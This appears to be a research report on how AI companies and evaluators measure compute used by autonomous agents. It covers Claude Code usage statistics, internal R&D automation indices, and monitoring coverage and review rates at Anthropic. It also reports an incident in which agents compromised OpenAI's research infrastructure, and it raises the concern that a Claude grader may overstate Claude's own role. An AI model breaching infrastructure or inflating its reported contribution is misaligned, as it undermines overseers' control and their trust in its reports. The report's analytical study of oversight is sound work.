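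Users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval more often as they gained experience, from about 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving each action to watching Claude Code work and intervening when needed.

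That explanation is reasonable, but the experienced users may also have been a different kind of user from the start. The comparison covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to approve everything automatically from their first week.

Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 17% of interruptions, users stepped in because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. This is one of the few findings that bear on wasted compute, although interruptions reflect users' patience and don't measure how much machine time Claude had used.

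On the public interface, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. That share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. About 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

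Anthropic treats the 73% figure as an upper bound, so the firmer finding is that at least about a quarter of calls had no person visibly involved, though someone may have reviewed the work later. A person who was involved "in some way" also may not have approved the particular step, so the study does not measure the share of unapproved steps, which the narrower definitions of agent-initiated compute require.

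The figure for irreversible actions is more sensitive to labelling errors because it is so low. Even if every action in the sample were reversible, Claude would produce the published figure by wrongly labelling 0.8% of them as irreversible. Claude could also have missed irreversible actions whose effects were not apparent from the conversation.

### Why these figures do not measure compute

An agent can run for a long time while using little compute. At 50 tokens a second, a model that writes for an entire 45-minute turn produces 135,000 tokens, but one that spends 40 of those minutes waiting for tests produces only 15,000. Generation speed also varies. Anthropic notes that its Fast Mode for Claude Opus 4.6 generated output 2.5 times faster than the regular version, which would shorten the first turn to 18 minutes for the same number of tokens. Subagents can also finish a task sooner by working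 at the same time, while using as much compute as a single agent would, or more.

Turn length and compute use could therefore move in opposite directions. A median and an extreme percentile are also not enough to calculate total running time, which requires the number of turns and their average length.

The sample of tool calls has a different bias. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, an agent that makes many calls is more likely to appear than one that makes few. If 90% of runs make two calls each and the other 10% make 100 each, the longer runs account for about 85% of all calls. Coding agents tend to have long runs. In *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of logs from coding agents on GitHub, sessions average about 46 tool calls.

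This bias makes it harder to estimate how many customers use agents for a given purpose. For estimating compute it is partly an advantage, since long runs use more compute. But the sample weights every call equally, regardless of how many tokens it used or how large the model was, so software engineering's share of compute could be well above or below its share of calls.

Anthropic did not weight the approval rates by tokens either. If 40% of experienced users' sessions ran with automatic approval and each used three times as many tokens as other sessions, they would account for two-thirds of the tokens. The share of compute used under automatic approval could therefore be much larger than the share of sessions, or smaller if people mostly use automatic approval for quick jobs.

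### What happens after each prompt

A later study comes closer to measuring how much work a single human instruction starts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, each prompt led to about ten actions by Claude, such as reading a file or running a command, and to 2,400 words of output. Some prompts led to more than 100 actions.

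A classifier also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

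These results matter for defining agent-initiated compute because most decisions that use machine time, such as when to rerun a failed job, are about execution. Most Claude Code compute would be human-initiated if the definition depended on who chose the goal, but agent-initiated if it depended on who chose the individual step. However, the results measure shares of decisions, and shares of compute could differ because starting a training job uses far more compute than renaming a file.

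In typical sessions by novices at a task, each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in experts' sessions. Part of this gap arises because experts bring different work. After the researchers adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each step on the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40% more actions and 60% more output, far less than the unadjusted fivefold difference in words.

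Output word counts still exclude most of what the model processes. A session of four turns at 2,400 words each would produce about 9,600 words, or very roughly 13,000 tokens. It would also contain around 40 actions, but the study does not report how much text the model read before each one, how much of that text came from the cache, or how large the model was.

Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying programs and running data pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%. Sessions spent operating software are the most likely to start jobs on other machines, so if the trend continued after April, a growing part of agents' compute may lie outside Anthropic's records. The study can't confirm this, because a session counts the same whether its pipeline runs for a minute or a week.

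The researchers checked their classifiers against telemetry that Claude Code records automatically. The telemetry showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that a classifier had labelled as creating or changing code. This is stronger support than a test on synthetic chats, but it covers only code changes, which the software can record directly. There is no similar record of who made a decision, so the shares for planning and execution depend on a model's reading of the transcript.

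The study covers only interactive sessions, so it would exclude a script that starts Claude Code every night. Anthropic says that non-interactive use is "a substantial share of activity" and that finding a way to measure it is a priority.

### Token use in the Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, now includes data on tokens. Earlier editions looked mainly at the kinds of task people gave Claude. In September 2025, Anthropic first examined companies' use of the public interface, and in January 2026 it had Claude score transcripts for autonomy, complexity and success (Anthropic, 2026). The June 2026 report comes closest to measuring compute. It added the number of tokens per conversation, including those Claude uses for internal reasoning, but only relative to a typical conversation.

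Work conversations in which people built apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while those that produced an explanation typically used about a fifth as many as the median. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the lowest-paid third. The types of output for which people left more decisions to Claude also tended to use more tokens, with a correlation of 0.68. This supports the idea that autonomy and compute rise together, but the correlation is across about 30 types of output, not individual conversations. Building an app may use more tokens and leave more decisions to Claude simply because it is a large project.

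The token counts cover ordinary chats and the office agent Cowork, but not Claude Code or the public interface, where customers run most of their coding agents. Anthropic also did not adjust the counts for the model used, so two conversations with equal token counts can differ widely in compute.

The omission of Claude Code matters because people use it differently. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions also ran more often on Opus, Anthropic's range of highly capable models (54%, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations). Anyone who applied the chat and Cowork figures to Claude Code would probably underestimate both how much work each prompt starts and how much compute each token needs.

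Earlier editions used seven-day samples, but the June report drew on telemetry that samples a small part of every day's conversations. Daily sampling could reveal within days a sudden change in how agents work, if Anthropic also recorded tokens by model and included Claude Code.

Anthropic's more recent work still focuses on tasks. In November 2026, it released a study of how scientists use Claude, based on 207,049 sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions. Data analysis can mean summing a spreadsheet or processing terabytes on a rented cluster, so these shares are weak evidence of how much compute the sessions used.

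### OpenAI's study of Codex

OpenAI's regular usage reports, called Signals, cover ChatGPT. Its main study of agents, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The study compared personal accounts, organisations' accounts and OpenAI's own staff. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026.

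The study measures use partly by output tokens, which are the tokens a model writes. Over 28 days up to June 2026, fewer than 1% of active personal users used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of personal users' output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT. The average Codex user therefore generated at least about twenty times as many tokens in Codex as the average ChatGPT user did in ChatGPT. Among organisational users, 17.3% used Codex, which produced 63.3% of their output tokens.

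Because use is so concentrated, the method of averaging matters a great deal. In organisations for which OpenAI had good data on job titles, the average engineer produced 26.8% of their output tokens with Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of all the output tokens that engineers generated. The first figure is low because it gives the many engineers who did not use Codex at all the same weight as the heaviest users. Only the second is evidence of where the computing went.

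Codex's share of tokens is an imperfect measure of the share produced by agents. In the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool, so some Codex use is plain conversation and some ChatGPT use involves an agent. Because ChatGPT has far more users, even a small share of its traffic could be a large amount of agent activity. Johnston and colleagues also report shares and growth rates instead of token totals, and they leave out the tokens that the models read, so their study cannot support even a rough estimate of compute in FLOP.

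The study measured the difficulty of each request by how long an experienced person would need to complete it, as estimated by a classifier. It used a random sample of 0.1% of personal users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The share of these users who made at least one request estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Some of this rise may reflect heavier use, because someone who sends more requests is more likely to send at least one hard one. The estimates are also a poor guide to machine time, since a model may finish a day of human work in minutes.

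Johnston and colleagues measured running time by adding up how long each user's agents were active during a day, so two agents working at once for an hour counted as two hours. Between early April and June 2026, the 99th percentile of daily running time rose by roughly 25% among organisations' users and 50% among personal users. The typical user outside OpenAI ran Codex only occasionally, and about two-thirds never had two agents working at the same time during the week studied.

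The measure counts pauses of up to 30 minutes, such as when an agent waits for a tool, and excludes longer ones because they usually mean the agent is waiting for its user. This rule works fairly well for measuring how busy an agent is, but it can mislead about how much compute the agent uses. If an agent waits 25 minutes for a slow website to reply, the measure counts those minutes as running time even though the model is idle. If the agent waits three hours for a training job, as in the support-ticket example, the measure excludes the whole wait, although the job may use far more compute than the rest of the run.

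OpenAI also left out non-interactive runs, such as those started by a script. The published running times for both Claude Code and Codex therefore exclude the runs in which people are least involved. Anthropic's sample from the public interface can include such runs, but only as separate tool calls that Anthropic can't add up into whole runs.

A 2026 study described by Johnston and colleagues took another approach, comparing two products from the search company Perplexity on matched tasks. Computer, the more autonomous product, did substantially more of the work for its users than the search product and finished sooner. A provider could also measure how much autonomy adds to compute use by recording the tokens and machine time both products used on the same tasks. Differences in the difficulty of people's requests would then not distort the result.

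## What AI companies report about their own agents

Researchers at AI companies also use agents to write code, run experiments and monitor training runs, often with models not yet available to customers. These companies can see more than most other providers because they serve the model, run the agent product and control many of the machines where their agents start jobs. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published figures on their internal use of agents.

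### Three metrics for internal use

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed fourteen metrics for how far AI companies have automated their own research and development (R&D) and how this affects AI progress and human oversight. It was published in March, six months before Anthropic and OpenAI released detailed reports. Three of the metrics concern compute or the permission to use it.

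To show the distribution of its compute usage, a company would report how many FLOP it uses for pre-training (the long initial training on a large body of data), mid-training, post-training (later training that shapes a model's skills and behaviour), evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. Internal inference includes running the company's own coding and research agents. If internal inference grows faster than inference for customers, AI is probably doing more of the company's research, because ordinary company growth would tend to raise both.

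Chan and colleagues rate this metric's feasibility as moderate to high. Companies already track compute closely to control costs, and they reserve hardware months ahead for pre-training. The main difficulty is sorting the work into categories. The researchers suggest using one classifier for jobs submitted to a computing cluster and another, similar to Anthropic's Clio, for agent and chat logs. They rate the metric's sensitivity as high because competitors would learn how much compute a company has and how productively it uses it. The split between categories can also change for reasons unrelated to automation, such as a more efficient model or pressure from investors, and companies with different workflows may define the categories differently.

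These categories would split up agent-initiated compute. If the support-ticket run took place inside an AI company, its model calls would count as internal inference. Its training job, which used 35 times as many FLOP, would count as post-training or an experiment, the same category as jobs that human researchers started.

The capital share of R&D spending measures money instead of operations:

capital share (%) = 100 × compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending

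Total spending includes labour, compute and all other costs. As AI takes over work from people, compute's share of that spending should rise. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of measuring this share as high, because companies already record R&D spending for budgets and taxes, and tax rules offer a shared definition of R&D. They rate its sensitivity as moderate, since it reveals how a company divides its spending but not which techniques it uses.

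The ratio is easy to calculate but ambiguous. If a company spends $3 billion on compute and $1 billion on everything else, its capital share is 75%. A one-third fall in the price of compute would lower that share to 67% without any change in who did the work. A larger training run or wasteful use of machines would raise the share. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with the distribution of compute, which would at least separate inference spending from training spending.

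An AI permission list records which actions a company's agents may take and how much human review each action needs. These could include changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data. For each action, the company would state the default rule and any important exceptions. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as moderate to high, because any company that gives research tasks to agents has to make these decisions anyway. The sensitivity is also moderate to high, since a detailed list could expose security weaknesses, though a general summary would reveal less.

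Written permissions may differ from practice if managers grant exceptions freely or reviewers approve requests without looking at them. The listed actions also have to be specific enough to be informative but general enough to compare between companies. A list doesn't show how reliable the agents are, which affects how much supervision they need.

The permission list comes closest to showing who decides on a step, but it doesn't record how much machine time the step uses. None of the fourteen metrics gives the total machine time of jobs that agents started without approval, though a company could calculate it by combining the permission list with its job records.

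### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of the company's AI R&D Claude performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates compute. Anthropic's earlier *When AI builds itself* had argued that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that direct evidence from inside companies is necessary. Anthropic had already reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the September post. The new index of Claude's share of AI R&D covers model development as a whole, not just code.

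The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. At AL3, AI collaborates with people, and at AL4 it leads, doing most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

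IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks. It sorted these into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

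This method covers far more kinds of work than a count of code, but it can only find tasks that left a written trace, so it may miss decisions made in conversation. Claude also both gathered the evidence and graded it, so the two steps may share errors. If Claude tends to overstate its own part in a project, a second copy of Claude may not detect this. Park writes that outsiders would need a shared method, and a check of the grader by a third party or another company's model, to verify the index.

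The jump from under 1% to 26% also depends on where the scale sets the boundaries between levels. At least 64% of the work in August was at AL3, one level below AI leadership. If Claude improved slightly at many of these tasks at once, the 26% figure could more than double within months, even though each task had changed little. The figure could also barely change while Claude takes over more of the work, if a few steps that Claude still can't lead keep most tasks at AL3.

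The index, like the shares of decisions in Anthropic's Claude Code study, does not measure compute. If people make the decisions about large training runs themselves and leave bug fixes to Claude, Claude could lead a quarter of the work but account for far less than a quarter of the compute.

### How many agents run and who checks them

According to Park, about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. The company also analysed more than a billion decisions its agents made that month. If 30,000 was typical and all the decisions came from this platform, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average. Because an agent may spend much of that time waiting, the number of agents doesn't reliably indicate how much compute they used.

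Anthropic measures oversight by coverage (the share of agents' actions that pass through a monitor), review latency (how long reviews take) and escalation rate. It reports coverage of 100%. One monitoring system checks actions before agents carry them out and can block or change them. It blocked about one in 47,000 actions, or at least 20,000 in the month. Another system checks completed work. IT之家 reports that this system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and that a person reviews the 50 or so with the highest priority.

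People review only about one in every 2,000 of the transcripts that the software flags as suspicious. Even a monitor that examines every action can wrongly let some through. Park notes that outsiders would need to know how often the monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and to test the monitors independently.

The coverage figure may be the most useful one in the post for measuring compute. If monitoring covers every action, it also covers every command an agent uses to start an experiment or a training job. Anthropic would then have most of the records it needs to add up the compute its agents trigger. It would still have to match the commands to the cluster's job records and separate the jobs a person approved from the rest.

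### How Anthropic divides its compute

Anthropic said it was interested in compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company estimated that safety research used about 6% of its AI R&D compute in the week from 13 to 20 July 2026. This figure covers only R&D compute, so it does not show what share of the company's total compute went to safety.

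Anthropic warns against treating the 6% as a measure of its overall safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A single week can also be unrepresentative. If a training run that used 40% of R&D compute ended and nothing replaced it, safety's share would rise from 6% to 10% even if safety research used the same amount of compute as before.

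The post contains a second percentage, 12%, and published summaries conflict on what it measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven research. In Park's table, it is the share of AI-led R&D compute that went to safety. If EconoTimes is right, Anthropic has published the share of R&D compute that AI-led work used. If Park's table is right, that share is unknown but can't be more than half, because safety work made up 12% of AI-led compute and only 6% of all R&D compute.

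On either reading, Anthropic must have separated AI-led work from the rest in its compute records, so this is the closest any of the three companies has come to a figure for agent-initiated compute. But "AI-led" describes a whole piece of work, so the category does not isolate the compute that agents chose to use. Even if a researcher ordered the largest training job in an AI-led project, its compute would count as AI-led. The compute would not count if an agent decided on its own to rerun a failed experiment in a collaborative project.

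In the support-ticket run, the agents did most of the work and the employee approved only the training job. A classifier would probably label the whole run AI-led, which would make its compute total about 36 times the total for unapproved steps alone.

A classifier also assigned the work to these categories, so its errors affect the shares. Park reports that outside verification would require Anthropic to publish the category definitions with the figures and let someone rerun the classifier on a random sample. For a compute share, the sample should give large jobs more weight, since one mislabelled training run could outweigh thousands of small experiments.

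### OpenAI's figures in dollars and workdays

OpenAI measures internal use mainly in money and running time. In mid-August 2026, its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the user at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, according to the company's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). If both figures describe the same group, the average was at least $940 a day, because a tenth used at least $7,000 and another 40% used at least $600. The true average was probably much higher.

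"Researcher" here means any member of the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The figures cover most of their use of coding agents, but not all of it, because the tools change quickly.

OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, put the median at $2,400 a day, four times the August figure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts top researchers' use at up to $23,000 a day. Compute use has not necessarily risen as fast as spending. If researchers switch to a model that costs twice as much per token, their spending doubles even if they use the same number of tokens.

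List prices are also an awkward unit for a company that doesn't pay them. They include a profit margin, and an unreleased model has no list price unless the company assigns one. Outsiders also can't easily convert the dollars into tokens. At $15 per million output tokens, the price implied by the example from Bollinger and colleagues, $2,400 buys 160 million tokens. If cached text cost a fiftieth as much, the same money would buy 8 billion cached tokens. The real mix lies between these extremes, but outsiders can't tell where from OpenAI's figure.

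The dollar figures cover the agents' own inference but not the experiments and training jobs the agents start. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. It notes that the rise accompanied greater use of Codex, but also that the company had much more compute available. The count doesn't separate experiments started by agents from those started by people.

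OpenAI's other main measure compares agents' running time with human labour. In mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days per human workday. That is 24.8 hours, or about one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time. As with the running times in OpenAI's study of Codex users, an hour in which an agent mostly waits can count as much as an hour of constant writing.

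OpenAI also classified its coding agents' tokens by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of the phases of AI research. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, while high-level planning remained a tiny part of the output. The breakdown covers only tokens, so it leaves out the machines that the monitored runs occupied.

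OpenAI measures its agents' autonomy by whether they finish tasks without help. In October 2026, they completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Longer tasks needed more supervision. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

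The September report also includes data on graphics processors (GPUs). These data come closer to measuring compute than anything else OpenAI published about its internal use. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 7 August, it imposed further restrictions on Astra, then its most capable model class. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, fell by 59.2%. Allocations to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

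For a 17.2% rise to offset 85% of a 59.2% fall, the other models must have started with nearly three times as many GPUs as Astra. Astra's share was therefore about a quarter of the analysed total, and the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that researchers found other uses for the machines. Data on the restricted model alone would have shown a large drop in compute, but not that most of that compute had moved elsewhere.

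Even these data do not show who started the jobs. They count allocated GPUs, which may sit idle, and cover only certain reinforcement-learning work, so they do not give a total for OpenAI's research.

### Google DeepMind's code changes and the role of compute

Google DeepMind has been more cautious. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate.

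By this count, about 12% of code changes needed no human help. The test is strict because any steering disqualifies a change, but it counts a one-line fix the same as a new training system. It also leaves out the tokens an agent used to write the code and the jobs the code later ran.

The company's position became less clear the next month. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, an article in The News International, reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements might refer to different periods or different kinds of progress, but they show that a single figure for the share of code changes is weak evidence of how much AI contributes to progress.

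In October, Google DeepMind had credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and greater organisational investment. A similar question arises at Anthropic, where the evaluator METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in R&D to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below half after accounting for growth in R&D compute. One version of the argument uses this model:

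software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour includes work by people and AI. In this model, doubling labour alone raises the speed of progress by about 46%, doubling compute alone raises it by about 37%, and doubling both doubles it. A company whose agents double its research labour has a strong reason to buy more compute for the additional experiments. Whether that compute counts as part of AI's contribution is largely a matter of definition. The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this formula.

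The capital share proposed by Chan and colleagues has the same problem. More spending on compute could be a sign that agents are doing more research, or it could itself be the reason progress is faster.

### What training compute adds

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than additional compute to the growth in capabilities in recent years.

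This gives outsiders a rare figure in FLOP, but they can't use it to convert Anthropic's July percentages into amounts. R&D compute also includes experiments, evaluations and internal inference, and a training run can last for months while the July figures cover a week. The correction shows the risk of filling such gaps with guesses. If someone estimates R&D compute from a training figure that is double the true value, and then takes 12% of that estimate, the result will be double the true value too.

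The number still helps in judging scale. Suppose that each of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform produced 5 million tokens a day, the output of a very active agent, using the model with 100 billion active parameters from the earlier examples. Together they would use 3 × 10^22 FLOP a day, or about 1.1 × 10^25 a year. That is roughly a ninth of 10^26 FLOP, and it excludes attention and any jobs the agents started. The real amount could be several times higher or lower, but under these assumptions, a year of internal inference would use a non-negligible amount of compute compared with training a frontier model.

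### Why the figures cannot be added or ranked

The main disclosures differ in almost every respect that matters for a comparison.

| Figure | Unit | Population | Period | Definition of autonomy | Missing or withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, in IT之家: 26% | Share of research work | Sampled model-development tasks | August 2026 | AI does most of the task; people supervise | Compute used by each task |
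| Anthropic's agents, in Park: about 30,000 | Agents running at once | Most-used internal platform | August 2026 | None | Tokens, model sizes, triggered jobs |
| Anthropic's compute, in EconoTimes: 6% and 12% | Share of compute | AI R&D | 13–20 July 2026 | Work labelled AI-led, for the 12% only | Total behind the shares; who started each job |
| OpenAI: $600, then $2,400 | Dollars a day at list prices, median | Research organisation | Mid-August, then November report | None | Token mix, real cost, triggered jobs |
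| OpenAI: 3.1 | Agent-workdays per human workday | Research organisation | Mid-August 2026 | None | Tokens, idle time, triggered jobs |
| OpenAI's tasks, in Udinmwen: 46% | Share of tasks completed | Tasks given to agents that would take a person 2–4 hours | October 2026 | Finished without human help | Compute used by each task |
| Google DeepMind: about 12% | Share of code changes | The company's code | October 2026 report | No human steering or contribution | Tokens and machine time |

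The percentages for OpenAI (46%), Anthropic (26%) and Google DeepMind (12%) are not a reliable way to rank the companies by autonomy, because one company could truthfully report very different percentages for the same month. Suppose its researchers had 100 tasks and gave 50 to agents, which finished 23 without help. The company could report that agents completed 46% of the tasks they received or 23% of all tasks. If the researchers became more careful about which tasks they handed over, the first figure could rise while agents did less of the work.

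The two companies also define autonomy differently. Anthropic's AL4 allows human supervision, while a task counts toward OpenAI's 46% only if the agent finishes it without help. If a researcher corrected the agent once, Anthropic could therefore classify the task as AI-led while OpenAI classified it as a failure to work unaided.

Adding the figures makes no sense either. OpenAI's dollars and agent-workdays describe many of the same runs, so adding them would count those runs twice. Anthropic's 30,000 is a number of agents at a given moment, while OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays is a ratio to human labour. To compare them, an outsider would need to know how many people used each company's agents, whether each company counts subagents separately and how it treats waiting time.

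Changes within one company's series are more informative, as long as the method stays the same. The rise in OpenAI's median from $600 to $2,400 is good evidence that its researchers rely much more on agents than they did in August, even if the increase in compute is uncertain. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and expects to revise them, so later figures may not be comparable with these.

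### Why companies withhold the rest

OpenAI says it has to balance transparency against protecting security and proprietary information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic removed it and gave a similar reason, describing the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

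These reasons are plausible for absolute amounts of compute. A competitor who knew how many FLOP a company used for each stage of training could learn something about its methods, efficiency and perhaps the timing of its next model. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive for much the same reason, and note that many leading companies stopped disclosing pre-training compute in 2024.

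Companies may have motives other than commercial secrecy for what they report. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate automation because it fears government intervention. It might also prefer to publish results that help it sell agents or recruit researchers. Since the companies collect the data themselves, outsiders can't easily tell whether a figure is too high or too low.

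Companies' stated reasons for withholding information are weaker when the information would tell competitors little about how to build a better model. For example, a company could publish the share of its R&D computing time that agents used without human approval, but not the total computing time. It could also say in general terms whether agents may start training runs on their own and above what size a person must approve them.

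## What third parties can measure

Third parties are those that measure agents' compute without providing or deploying the agents, such as auditors, researchers and governments. Some have worked inside AI companies or with the companies' own data, while others rely on public traces, such as power disclosures or code on GitHub. Inside access gets third parties much closer to the records they need, but the company can limit what they examine and publish. Public traces don't have these limits, but most are only loosely related to agent compute.

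### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much AI contributed to any speed-up. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the evaluators held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which the evaluators mostly used for data analysis. Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the company's unreleased models and worked only from records and interviews.

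Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less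 tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

The benchmark data alone are therefore compatible with anything from a slight speed-up to almost a tripling. METR also relied on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know where evidence is missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions but acknowledged that they made the work harder to check.

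Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a doubling and said the true figure could plausibly be above that. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration overall. An evaluator could compare public and private figures on agent compute in the same way, and could report whether they agree without publishing them.

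### What such an assessment could verify about compute

METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for the speed-up, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Tadepalli's argument that R&D compute explains much of the speed-up could still be right, because R&D compute also includes compute for experiments.

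METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. METR's assessment therefore doesn't verify Anthropic's claim that safety research used about 6% of its R&D compute in one week of July. It also gives no figure for the compute that agents chose to use.

Data on experiments would make METR's main finding easier to interpret. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tries to infer how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra reasons that a model's capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so if capabilities improve twice as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms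 must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour must become four to nine times faster for algorithmic progress to become two to three times faster, because the required speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra raises the labour estimate to perhaps ten times because good ideas become harder to find. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times on average, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

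The result depends on how much compute researchers had for experiments. If they had twice what the old trend would have given them, the range would fall from 4 to 9 down to 2 to 4.5. An evaluator would remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the growth rate of experimental compute, even without the absolute amount.

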